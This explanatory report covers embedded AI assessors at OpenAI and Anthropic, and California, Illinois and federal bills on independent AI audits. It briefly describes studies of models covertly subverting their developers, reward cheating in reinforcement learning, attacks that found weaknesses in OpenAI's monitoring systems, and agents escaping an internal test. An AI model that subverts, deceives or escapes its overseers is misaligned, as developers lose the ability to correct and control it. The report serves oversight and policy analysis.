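Apollo will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo plans to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of how it intervened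 in training, and behaviour that its monitoring systems have flagged.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms at length. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

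METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones, which can teach it to cheat if cheating works. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the monitors' reports. It will set its own priorities within this run, but the agreed scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

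OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking these systems and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in October.

Transluce has the shortest engagement, six weeks from early December. It will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating after the main stage of training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

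Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. This is a serious gap, because a developer's own staff and systems are the first to be exposed to its internal models. As a partial remedy, the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a model's release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

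Goodfire's work is different. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work fits what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation better than it fits independent assessment. He also notes a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

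### What assessors can do with a conversation

Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could check the system's records and publish any gap they showed. Without those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

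An assessor has good reasons to check an employee's claim before publishing it. The employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an assessor that printed every rumour would soon lose its credibility. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm a claim that may embarrass it, and it controls access to most of the records that could otherwise prove the claim. A fairer rule might let the assessor publish an account that several employees had given separately, alongside OpenAI's denial.

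OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to by approving a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this rule and OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would probably not want to use either route.

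The table compares the arrangements on the usual five questions.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment but accepts free tokens | Anthropic funds Faculty's work | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
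| What can the assessor see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged documents and model architecture | Less than METR; SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Selected models, records and staff, which differ between projects |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can question publicly | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, subject to redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
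| What follows from a bad finding? | METR can publish it, and Anthropic decides what to change | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides, though a committee of its foundation's board gets Transluce's full findings |

### Is this employee-level access?

The description is mostly fair for METR at Anthropic. Its team has roughly the same access as employees who do similar work, and those employees can talk to it freely. The excluded categories do limit what METR can see, but many employees at a large company cannot see everything either. It is too early to say how well the arrangement works, particularly when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to keep private. The description does not apply to Anthropic's other evaluators, which have less access and fewer rights to publish.

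OpenAI's programme does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees are valuable to outside researchers because "they tell you what you're missing". Mother Jones notes that METR, in its October proposal for studying unreleased models, asked for access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee working on similar questions. OpenAI has offered its assessors some source code, but only what it considers relevant to each project.

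The assessors' tasks also differ from the pledge. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four projects does this, though he welcomes them as reasonable work by credible organisations. For example, Apollo could find out whether training rewarded a model for deception without learning whether managers had ignored a warning about it. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation had left a similar gap.

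OpenAI says embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Its plans with Transluce give that expectation some support. The two intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details.

### Why the companies want limits

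Even an AI company with nothing to hide has reasons to be cautious about outside evaluators. They would see many methods that make training faster, and a single one could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The risk is greater because the same few evaluators work for several developers. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to the other.

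Security is also a concern. METR disclosed two incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an assessor with secrets from several developers would be an attractive target. Company laptops and secure offices reduce this risk because the data never has to leave the developer's systems.

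These concerns justify some of the restrictions better than others. Barring a person from working inside two rivals at once seems reasonable, although it will reduce the number of available evaluators in a field with so few specialists. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's protocols for embedded work also include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for limiting which employees an evaluator can talk to, because a signed confidentiality agreement binds the evaluator no matter which employee provides the information.

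Letting employees watch evaluators at work might stop a leak, but it would do the most harm, because few people would criticise their employer to an outsider with a colleague nearby. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators already know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access involves a trade-off.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

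Around the start of October, while the companies were negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote on X that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

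Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said in a statement, covered in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal's sources said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it has not publicly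 said what else they did.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss staff who leak secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence. But contact with assessors was part of Korbak's job, and if the rules were unclear enough for an experienced researcher to break them without realising, other employees will probably say as little as possible to the next assessor. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating in writing what staff may share and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

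The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced six weeks later. All three researchers have still criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled hearing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already committed to employee-like access.

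### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve work more or less permanently at the largest banks, where they read internal records, attend meetings and get to know the staff. Much of what makes a bank dangerous is hard to see from its published accounts, and an AI developer's internal models and training are similarly hard to assess from outside. A resident team can also notice problems as they develop, and it depends less than an occasional visitor on what the company has prepared.

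METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath without the bank's permission. If they find serious problems, the agency can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives. Banks are legally required to pay the fees that fund the OCC. Gyges argues that an evaluator is no meaningful check on a company that can revoke its authority. Gyges also argues that METR is not independent enough, partly because some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses.

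Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. That concession weakens the argument somewhat, since Anthropic would now get bad publicity if it threw METR out. But it could still do so, and no law would require it to find a replacement.

The teams also differ in size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, or one for every 4,000 of the bank's roughly 260,000 employees. Anthropic is far smaller, so METR's team looks less understaffed by that measure. But staff numbers are a poor guide to how much there is to review at an AI developer, because its agents also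 produce records, and the Hugging Face investigators could not read them all.

Even 65 examiners did not prevent JPMorgan from losing more than $6 billion that year on trades made by its London office. Legal powers also don't help much if supervisors are slow to use them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time, and 31 of their warnings were still unresolved when it collapsed in March 2023.

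The public did not know about those warnings because bank examiners keep their findings confidential, partly to avoid causing bank runs. Publishing findings is the one area where METR has more freedom than a bank examiner. In the examiners' place, METR could have published all 31 warnings, apart from any redacted details, but it could not have made the bank act on them.

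## American laws and bills on independent AI audits

Embedded evaluators work inside AI companies only by invitation, but legislators in California, Illinois and Congress have tried to give outside assessment a legal basis. California's SB 813 lets the state recognise good assessors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois requires large developers to have an annual audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the very largest developers to use federally licensed assessors.

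### How California will designate assessors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is about 1,700 words long. It makes the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, responsible for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria and the procedures for removing an IVO. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

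An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests, measurements and methods it plans to use, with documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the methods behind its assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages conflicts of interest, so that financial ties do not affect its judgement;
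- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free from that company's control.

Letting applicants propose their own methods is sensible because assessors who use different methods are less likely to miss the same problems. But the agency will then have to judge whether unfamiliar methods work.

The procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must cover six kinds of failure: ignoring appropriate standards, making false statements, having conflicts of interest that impair its independence, keeping poor records, allowing cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. Including cybersecurity should reassure developers who fear that an assessor will fail to protect their secrets.

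Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and describes any changes to its funding, its governance or the information in its application. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to report its findings about any AI model, so legislators will not necessarily learn whether the systems it examined were safe.

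Designation also does not give an IVO a right to see a developer's internal evidence or to publish its own findings. Access and publication will still depend on private contracts, as they do for METR and Apollo now.

### Payment by the company under assessment

An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This bars companies from paying for a favorable result, but it would not have stopped Gujarat's factories from hiring lenient auditors.

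A market rate may also be a poor guide, as it was in Gujarat, where the usual fee often did not cover proper measurements. If AI developers mostly buy shallow assessments, the market rate will be the price of those. The California agency could guard against this by publishing its estimate of what a competent assessment should cost.

The ban on operational dependence is harder to interpret. Someone could argue that METR depends on developers operationally, because it needs their tokens and their permission to test unreleased models. The agency will probably have to read the phrase more narrowly, since otherwise hardly any frontier assessor would qualify.

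### What SB 813 leaves voluntary

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit in order to develop, release or run an AI system in California. The agency must state prominently on its website that it does not endorse any system. A company does not become liable merely for failing to follow a standard under the law.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court would weigh it with the other evidence. If a company's AI agent deleted a hospital's records and the hospital sued, the company could present a favourable audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The hospital could respond that the auditor never tested what the agent would do with access to medical records, or it could use an unfavourable audit as evidence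 that the company had ignored a warning.

This rule gives companies a mild incentive to hire an IVO, since they can show the audit to a court, but also a reason not to, since a bad audit could help the other side. Some companies may therefore pay for an audit and keep it private, as some New York employers seem to have done.

### How the legal shield disappeared

The bill was much more ambitious when Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in spring 2025. It followed Dean Ball's idea of giving developers legal protection in return for submitting to private oversight, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". The state attorney general would have designated private assessors, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable three-year terms. A developer certified by one of them would have had an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property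 damage, so it could have defeated a claim even if it had been negligent. Only intentional misconduct would have removed the protection.

Legislative staff strongly criticised this shield as "near total immunity" in an April 2025 analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in the certified AI that drives its cars but sends the cars onto public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer.

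The staff also expected private certifiers to lower their standards to win clients, and doubted that the attorney general could supervise them. A developer with a certificate would have had little financial reason to look for new dangers. Companies using its product could even have taken a risk by looking, because knowing about a danger might help prove that they had caused harm on purpose.

Consumer lawyers and business groups both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account, so companies did not need immunity. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies instead of creating new organisations. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "acceptable mitigation of risk" were too vague. The bill's only listed supporters were its sponsor,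 Fathom, and 21 individuals.

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The committee approved the weaker version by 10 votes to 0.

By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a new AI standards commission would designate IVOs, which would certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that no longer qualified. The consumer groups' opposition is a likely reason McNerney dropped the presumption, though the official analysis does not explain why he did. TechNet then complained, among other things, that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". This criticism was fair, because legal protection had been the main reason for a developer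 to take part. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the rules for assessors | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Attorney general | A defence against most injury and damage claims |
| After the April 2025 committee hearing | Attorney general | A presumption that it had taken due care |
| January 2026 | A new standards commission | No special protection |
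| July 2026 | A seven-member standards commission | An audit that counts as evidence but does not decide the case |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit that counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

### Why California dropped the commission

By the summer of 2026 the proposed commission had a larger job and would have written two levels of voluntary standards, one for compliance with state law and another for systems that went well beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists a broader group of supporters for this version, including the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic and investment organisation, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. The advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the seven commissioners, and McNerney agreed to let the legislature appoint two.

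The Chamber of Commerce still thought the plan unrealistic, arguing that AI is used in fields as different as healthcare and transport and that "no seven individuals" could have enough expertise to judge standards for all of them. This is an extreme case of the expertise problem that small regulators face, although the commission would also have had working groups and hired experts.

In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would probably cost the state tens of millions of dollars, with further costs every year. The commission would have been part of an agency that was five weeks old. The Department of Technology also warned that the commission's work would overlap with duties under SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

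By 24 August legislators had dropped the commission and both levels of standards, and had given a much smaller task to the Government Operations Agency. The official analyses give no reason for the change. The cost and the overlap seem enough to explain it, especially since that agency was the parent of the Department of Technology.

The version of 24 August defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. It was unclear whether an ordinary fee would count as financial dependence. In the version of 26 August, legislators removed the word "financial" and expressly allowed payment at market rates. A staff summary of the new version still described IVOs as "financially independent", although the definition no longer mentioned financial dependence.

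Anthropic, Encode and Fathom supported the final bill. Anthropic argued that ordinary auditors could check a company's internal controls, but that technical experts also needed to "check the homework" of AI developers by examining their models. The law would cost Anthropic little, since the company already works with outside evaluators and would not have to hire an IVO. Anthropic has also called for stronger rules. In June it proposed that the law require that evaluators see unredacted risk reports and be largely free to publish, with public or pooled money to keep them independent.

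The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, was the only opponent still on the official list. It thought the law did too little to ensure that IVOs would be competent. It also worried that voluntary audits would become expected in practice, because a court might ask why a company had not had one. The first objection is strong, but this legal pressure is one of the few reasons a reluctant developer might have to hire an IVO.

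SB 813 passed its final votes 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. McNerney calls it "the first such AI safety law in the nation" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That is fair if he means official recognition for assessors, but Illinois had already passed legislation requiring audits.

California's agency will decide who is fit to assess AI but, unlike the government in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, will not decide what result counts as safe.

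### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law creates a state register of AI auditors. Registration is a more basic form of recognition than designation as an IVO, which is meant for assessors with proven expertise in AI risk.

Under the version of California's AB 1405 that legislators considered in August 2025, AI auditors would have enrolled with the Government Operations Agency, and members of the public could have reported auditors' misconduct. The agency estimated that this would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The bill would also have required auditors to avoid conflicts of interest and protect confidential information, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

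California had not yet required any AI audits when legislators took up the two bills in the summer of 2026. SB 53 would originally have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. They also removed audits from a 2025 law on companion chatbots, and Newsom vetoed a bill on children's chatbots that had included audits in an earlier draft.

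Industry groups had called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and argued that California could not reasonably require audits while it had no way to tell who was a competent auditor. The Assembly privacy committee took this to be the main obstacle to compulsory audits, so the two laws can be seen as preparation for them. Omidyar Network's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026) supports the pair for a similar reason, calling them a "thoughtful and durable framework". Industry will no longer be able to oppose compulsory audits on the grounds that the state has no system for recognising auditors, but developers will not have to use the assessors on California's list unless a later law requires audits.

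### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois took the opposite approach with SB 315, enacted in 2026. A developer of large AI models must write and follow a safety framework if its annual revenue is more than $500 million. From 2028, it must also hire an independent third party every year to check whether it is complying with the law. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, a broader right than METR has under any of its agreements.

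According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures from it and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. To help readers judge the audit, the report names the people who worked on it, discloses their conflicts of interest and describes the evidence they examined.

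The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports. The developer must publish a high-level summary for the public. Developers have a reason to make that summary sound favourable, so it would be valuable for the auditor to confirm that it is fair, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315. The cost of audits is unlikely to protect them from competition, though Stigler might have suspected them of trying to burden smaller rivals. Developers with revenue below the threshold do not need an audit, and the simplest kind of frontier audit costs at most about $600,000, or 0.12% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold. A more serious problem is that the revenue threshold could miss a start-up that has a dangerous model and billions of dollars in investment, but little revenue yet.

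The main weakness of Illinois's SB 315 is that its auditors check compliance rather than safety. If a developer's framework promises to test once a year whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, and the developer does so, an auditor could correctly report that it had kept its promise, even if one test a year was far too few. SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few standards that everyone accepts, so a developer can choose an auditor that does less work.

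### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would ask assessors to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026.

The bill would create two levels of oversight, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. An independent auditor would check each year whether large frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks. "Very large" developers would also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, which would decide whether the framework adequately reduced catastrophic risk. According to another tracker, PolicyRisk, the threshold for a very large developer is $5 billion in revenue, and a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously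 injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

In the example of the single yearly test, the compliance auditor would still pass the company, but the IVO could find the plan inadequate. Somebody must decide how much protection is adequate. The first term that the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." It is probably the most important defined term, because a lenient reading could turn the stricter assessment into another formality.

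A federal under secretary would license the IVOs and oversee their work (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Several IVOs would compete, and they could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which has spent years promoting IVOs, supports the bill for much the same reason. The bill would also guarantee customers for IVOs.

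Fathom also points out that the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". This would work well for failures that happen often enough to notice. But a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people should be extremely rare, so a careless IVO could keep a clean record for many years. The government would need to find bad work before a disaster exposed it, for example by having a second IVO repeat some of the first one's tests.

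Developers could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion. For a company the size of Alphabet, the maximum for a single violation would be a small fraction of the EU's maximum fine. PolicyRisk adds that the commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would matter far more than a fine if officials were willing to use it quickly.

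An earlier draft law by the same two representatives, the Great American AI Act, would have required developers to give a licensed IVO prompt access to unredacted materials, staff and records, and to pay for a new round of verification twice a year. The agency in charge could have referred serious findings to the attorney general. CAISI would have issued the licences, putting licensing decisions closer to the government's own technical experts.

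### State laws and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and then seek penalties themselves for violations of the federal rules. This would be a useful safeguard against a federal administration that does not want to enforce the law.

Any federal law on audits will also raise the question of whether states may keep their own. TechNet warned California about a growing "patchwork" of rules, because Ohio was considering an IVO scheme and Connecticut a pilot programme. A single national licence would be simpler for developers and for the few assessors able to do the work. But if Congress blocked the Illinois law before enough federal IVOs had licences, developers could go for a year or more without a compulsory audit. Congress could avoid this by letting state requirements continue until the federal system worked.

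In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If both chambers do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections, but Donald Trump, who rejected AI guardrails in September, will still be able to veto a bill. The original sponsors came from both parties, which may help, but a federal licensing system cannot be counted on soon.

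### Who chooses, who pays and who acts

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an assessment? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 if its revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes, with continuing assessment for the very largest |
| Who selects and pays the assessor? | The developer, if it wants one | Whoever orders the audit | The developer | The developer, which must use a licensed IVO if it is very large |
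| Who oversees the assessor? | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency | Auditors must follow general auditing standards; two state bodies can read their reports | An under secretary licenses IVOs, and the government can revoke a licence |
| What does a bad finding trigger? | Nothing automatic, but it may count in a lawsuit | Nothing by itself | The report describes violations, and the attorney general can read it | Possible penalties for breaking the law and, in an emergency, limits on the model |

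None of the four measures would follow the Gujarat reform in assigning assessors to developers or paying assessors from a common fund, so developers could still shop for a lenient assessor. Licensing would narrow their choice only to the extent that the licensing body refused or removed bad assessors.

### Can a small agency choose good assessors?

Under SB 813, California's officials will have to distinguish good tests of frontier models from ones that only look impressive, rather than test the models themselves. This is a smaller task, since there may be only a few serious applicants and the agency can examine each over months. It is still difficult, and it requires people who understand how models behave under testing. California gave up its best chance to gather them in one place when it dropped the commission.

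The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know things that officials do not, and rivals should notice if one company tries to shape the rules in its own favour. But the engineers all work for companies that IVOs might assess, so they share an interest in undemanding rules. Academic specialists and assessors who do not plan to apply would be a useful counterweight.

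The agency can choose independent verification organizations (IVOs) more easily than it can notice when one has stopped doing good work. Much of its information will come from each IVO's report about itself. Complaints from the public will help little, because outsiders will rarely see enough of an audit to know that it was careless. Officials can miss problems even in public audits, as New York City's did with audits of hiring software. An AI agency without specialists could miss problems too, in documents that are much harder to understand.

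California's agency can go beyond the four criteria in the law, which are only a minimum. It could require an IVO to disclose how much of its income comes from each developer and to report every assessment that a client ended early. It could also require IVOs to keep records detailed enough for another assessor to repeat the work, and ask a university or the UK AI Security Institute to recheck a random sample of assessments.

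The four measures do less about lobbying. SB 813 lost its standards commission and its bar on financial dependence after industry groups criticised the bill. This looks a little like corrosive capture, but the record is too mixed to prove it. Consumer groups helped to remove the legal shield, which developers might have valued most, and the commission was expensive.

Illinois has done more than California to ensure that developers face an outside check, but less to ensure that the auditor is competent. A developer could meet both aims by hiring a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit, but neither law requires this. Illinois makes audits compulsory in 2028, and California's agency has until January 1 of that year to publish its criteria, so developers will probably have to choose auditors for their first compulsory audits before California has designated any IVOs.

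## What outsiders can judge from published information

Under the Illinois law, an auditor examines the company and the public reads a summary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on readers to check companies. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it says it did. Campaigners, academics and journalists have been making these comparisons all year. They are good at spotting weakened or broken promises, but they can rarely tell how dangerous a model is.

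### The argument for more readers

Daniel Kokotajlo argued for wide public scrutiny in April 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to keep it secret for months while using it to build something better. He guessed that companies already announce new frontier abilities about three to nine months after first having them.

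During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and concluded that the test was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with more speculation, because there are no laws like those of physics for predicting what goals a trained model will have.

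Kokotajlo wants developers to publish their best internal test scores once their models pass a set level. He also wants them to publish a "safety case", a written argument for why their systems do not endanger the public, and to let employees criticise it without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would have monitored access to models that developers still use only internally. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking for problems. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics.

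More readers are more likely to find an error in a safety case. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing it, 100 readers have a 63% chance of finding it between them, and 500 have a 99% chance. But extra readers cannot find mistakes that leave no trace in the published text, just as extra assessors cannot find dangers in a blind spot they all share. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would do better because they could examine the models, which is a form of inside access.

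Somebody also has to sort the valid criticisms from the mistaken ones. A large number of readers will make many mistaken criticisms, and a company that wants to ignore a correct objection can answer those instead.

### What has to happen after publication

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure rules on subjects such as car safety, toxic pollution and restaurant hygiene. They argue that publishing information achieves little unless people understand it and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it then notices and responds.

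Restaurants in Los Angeles, for example, have displayed hygiene grades in their windows since 1998. A diner who sees a C can eat elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. An early study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues reported in 2019 that the result did not hold up with better data. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

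An AI developer's safety framework is much harder for customers to use than a restaurant's hygiene grade posted in the window. Few customers will read a framework, and those who do may still choose a chatbot because it writes better emails. The people a catastrophe would harm may not be customers, so someone else has to act for them.

*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Attorneys general can follow a demand with a lawsuit, so a developer has good reason to respond. But they still have to understand what they read. The announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, when its agents had actually escaped from an internal test.

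### How the AI Safety Index works

Scorecards make technical documents easier to use by turning them into something like a restaurant grade. A prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition covers nine companies.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Staff also emailed each company 35 questions on subjects that are often private, including its whistleblowing policy and its financial ties to outside testers.

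Seven reviewers (six academics and the founder of the campaign group Encode) then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
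| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
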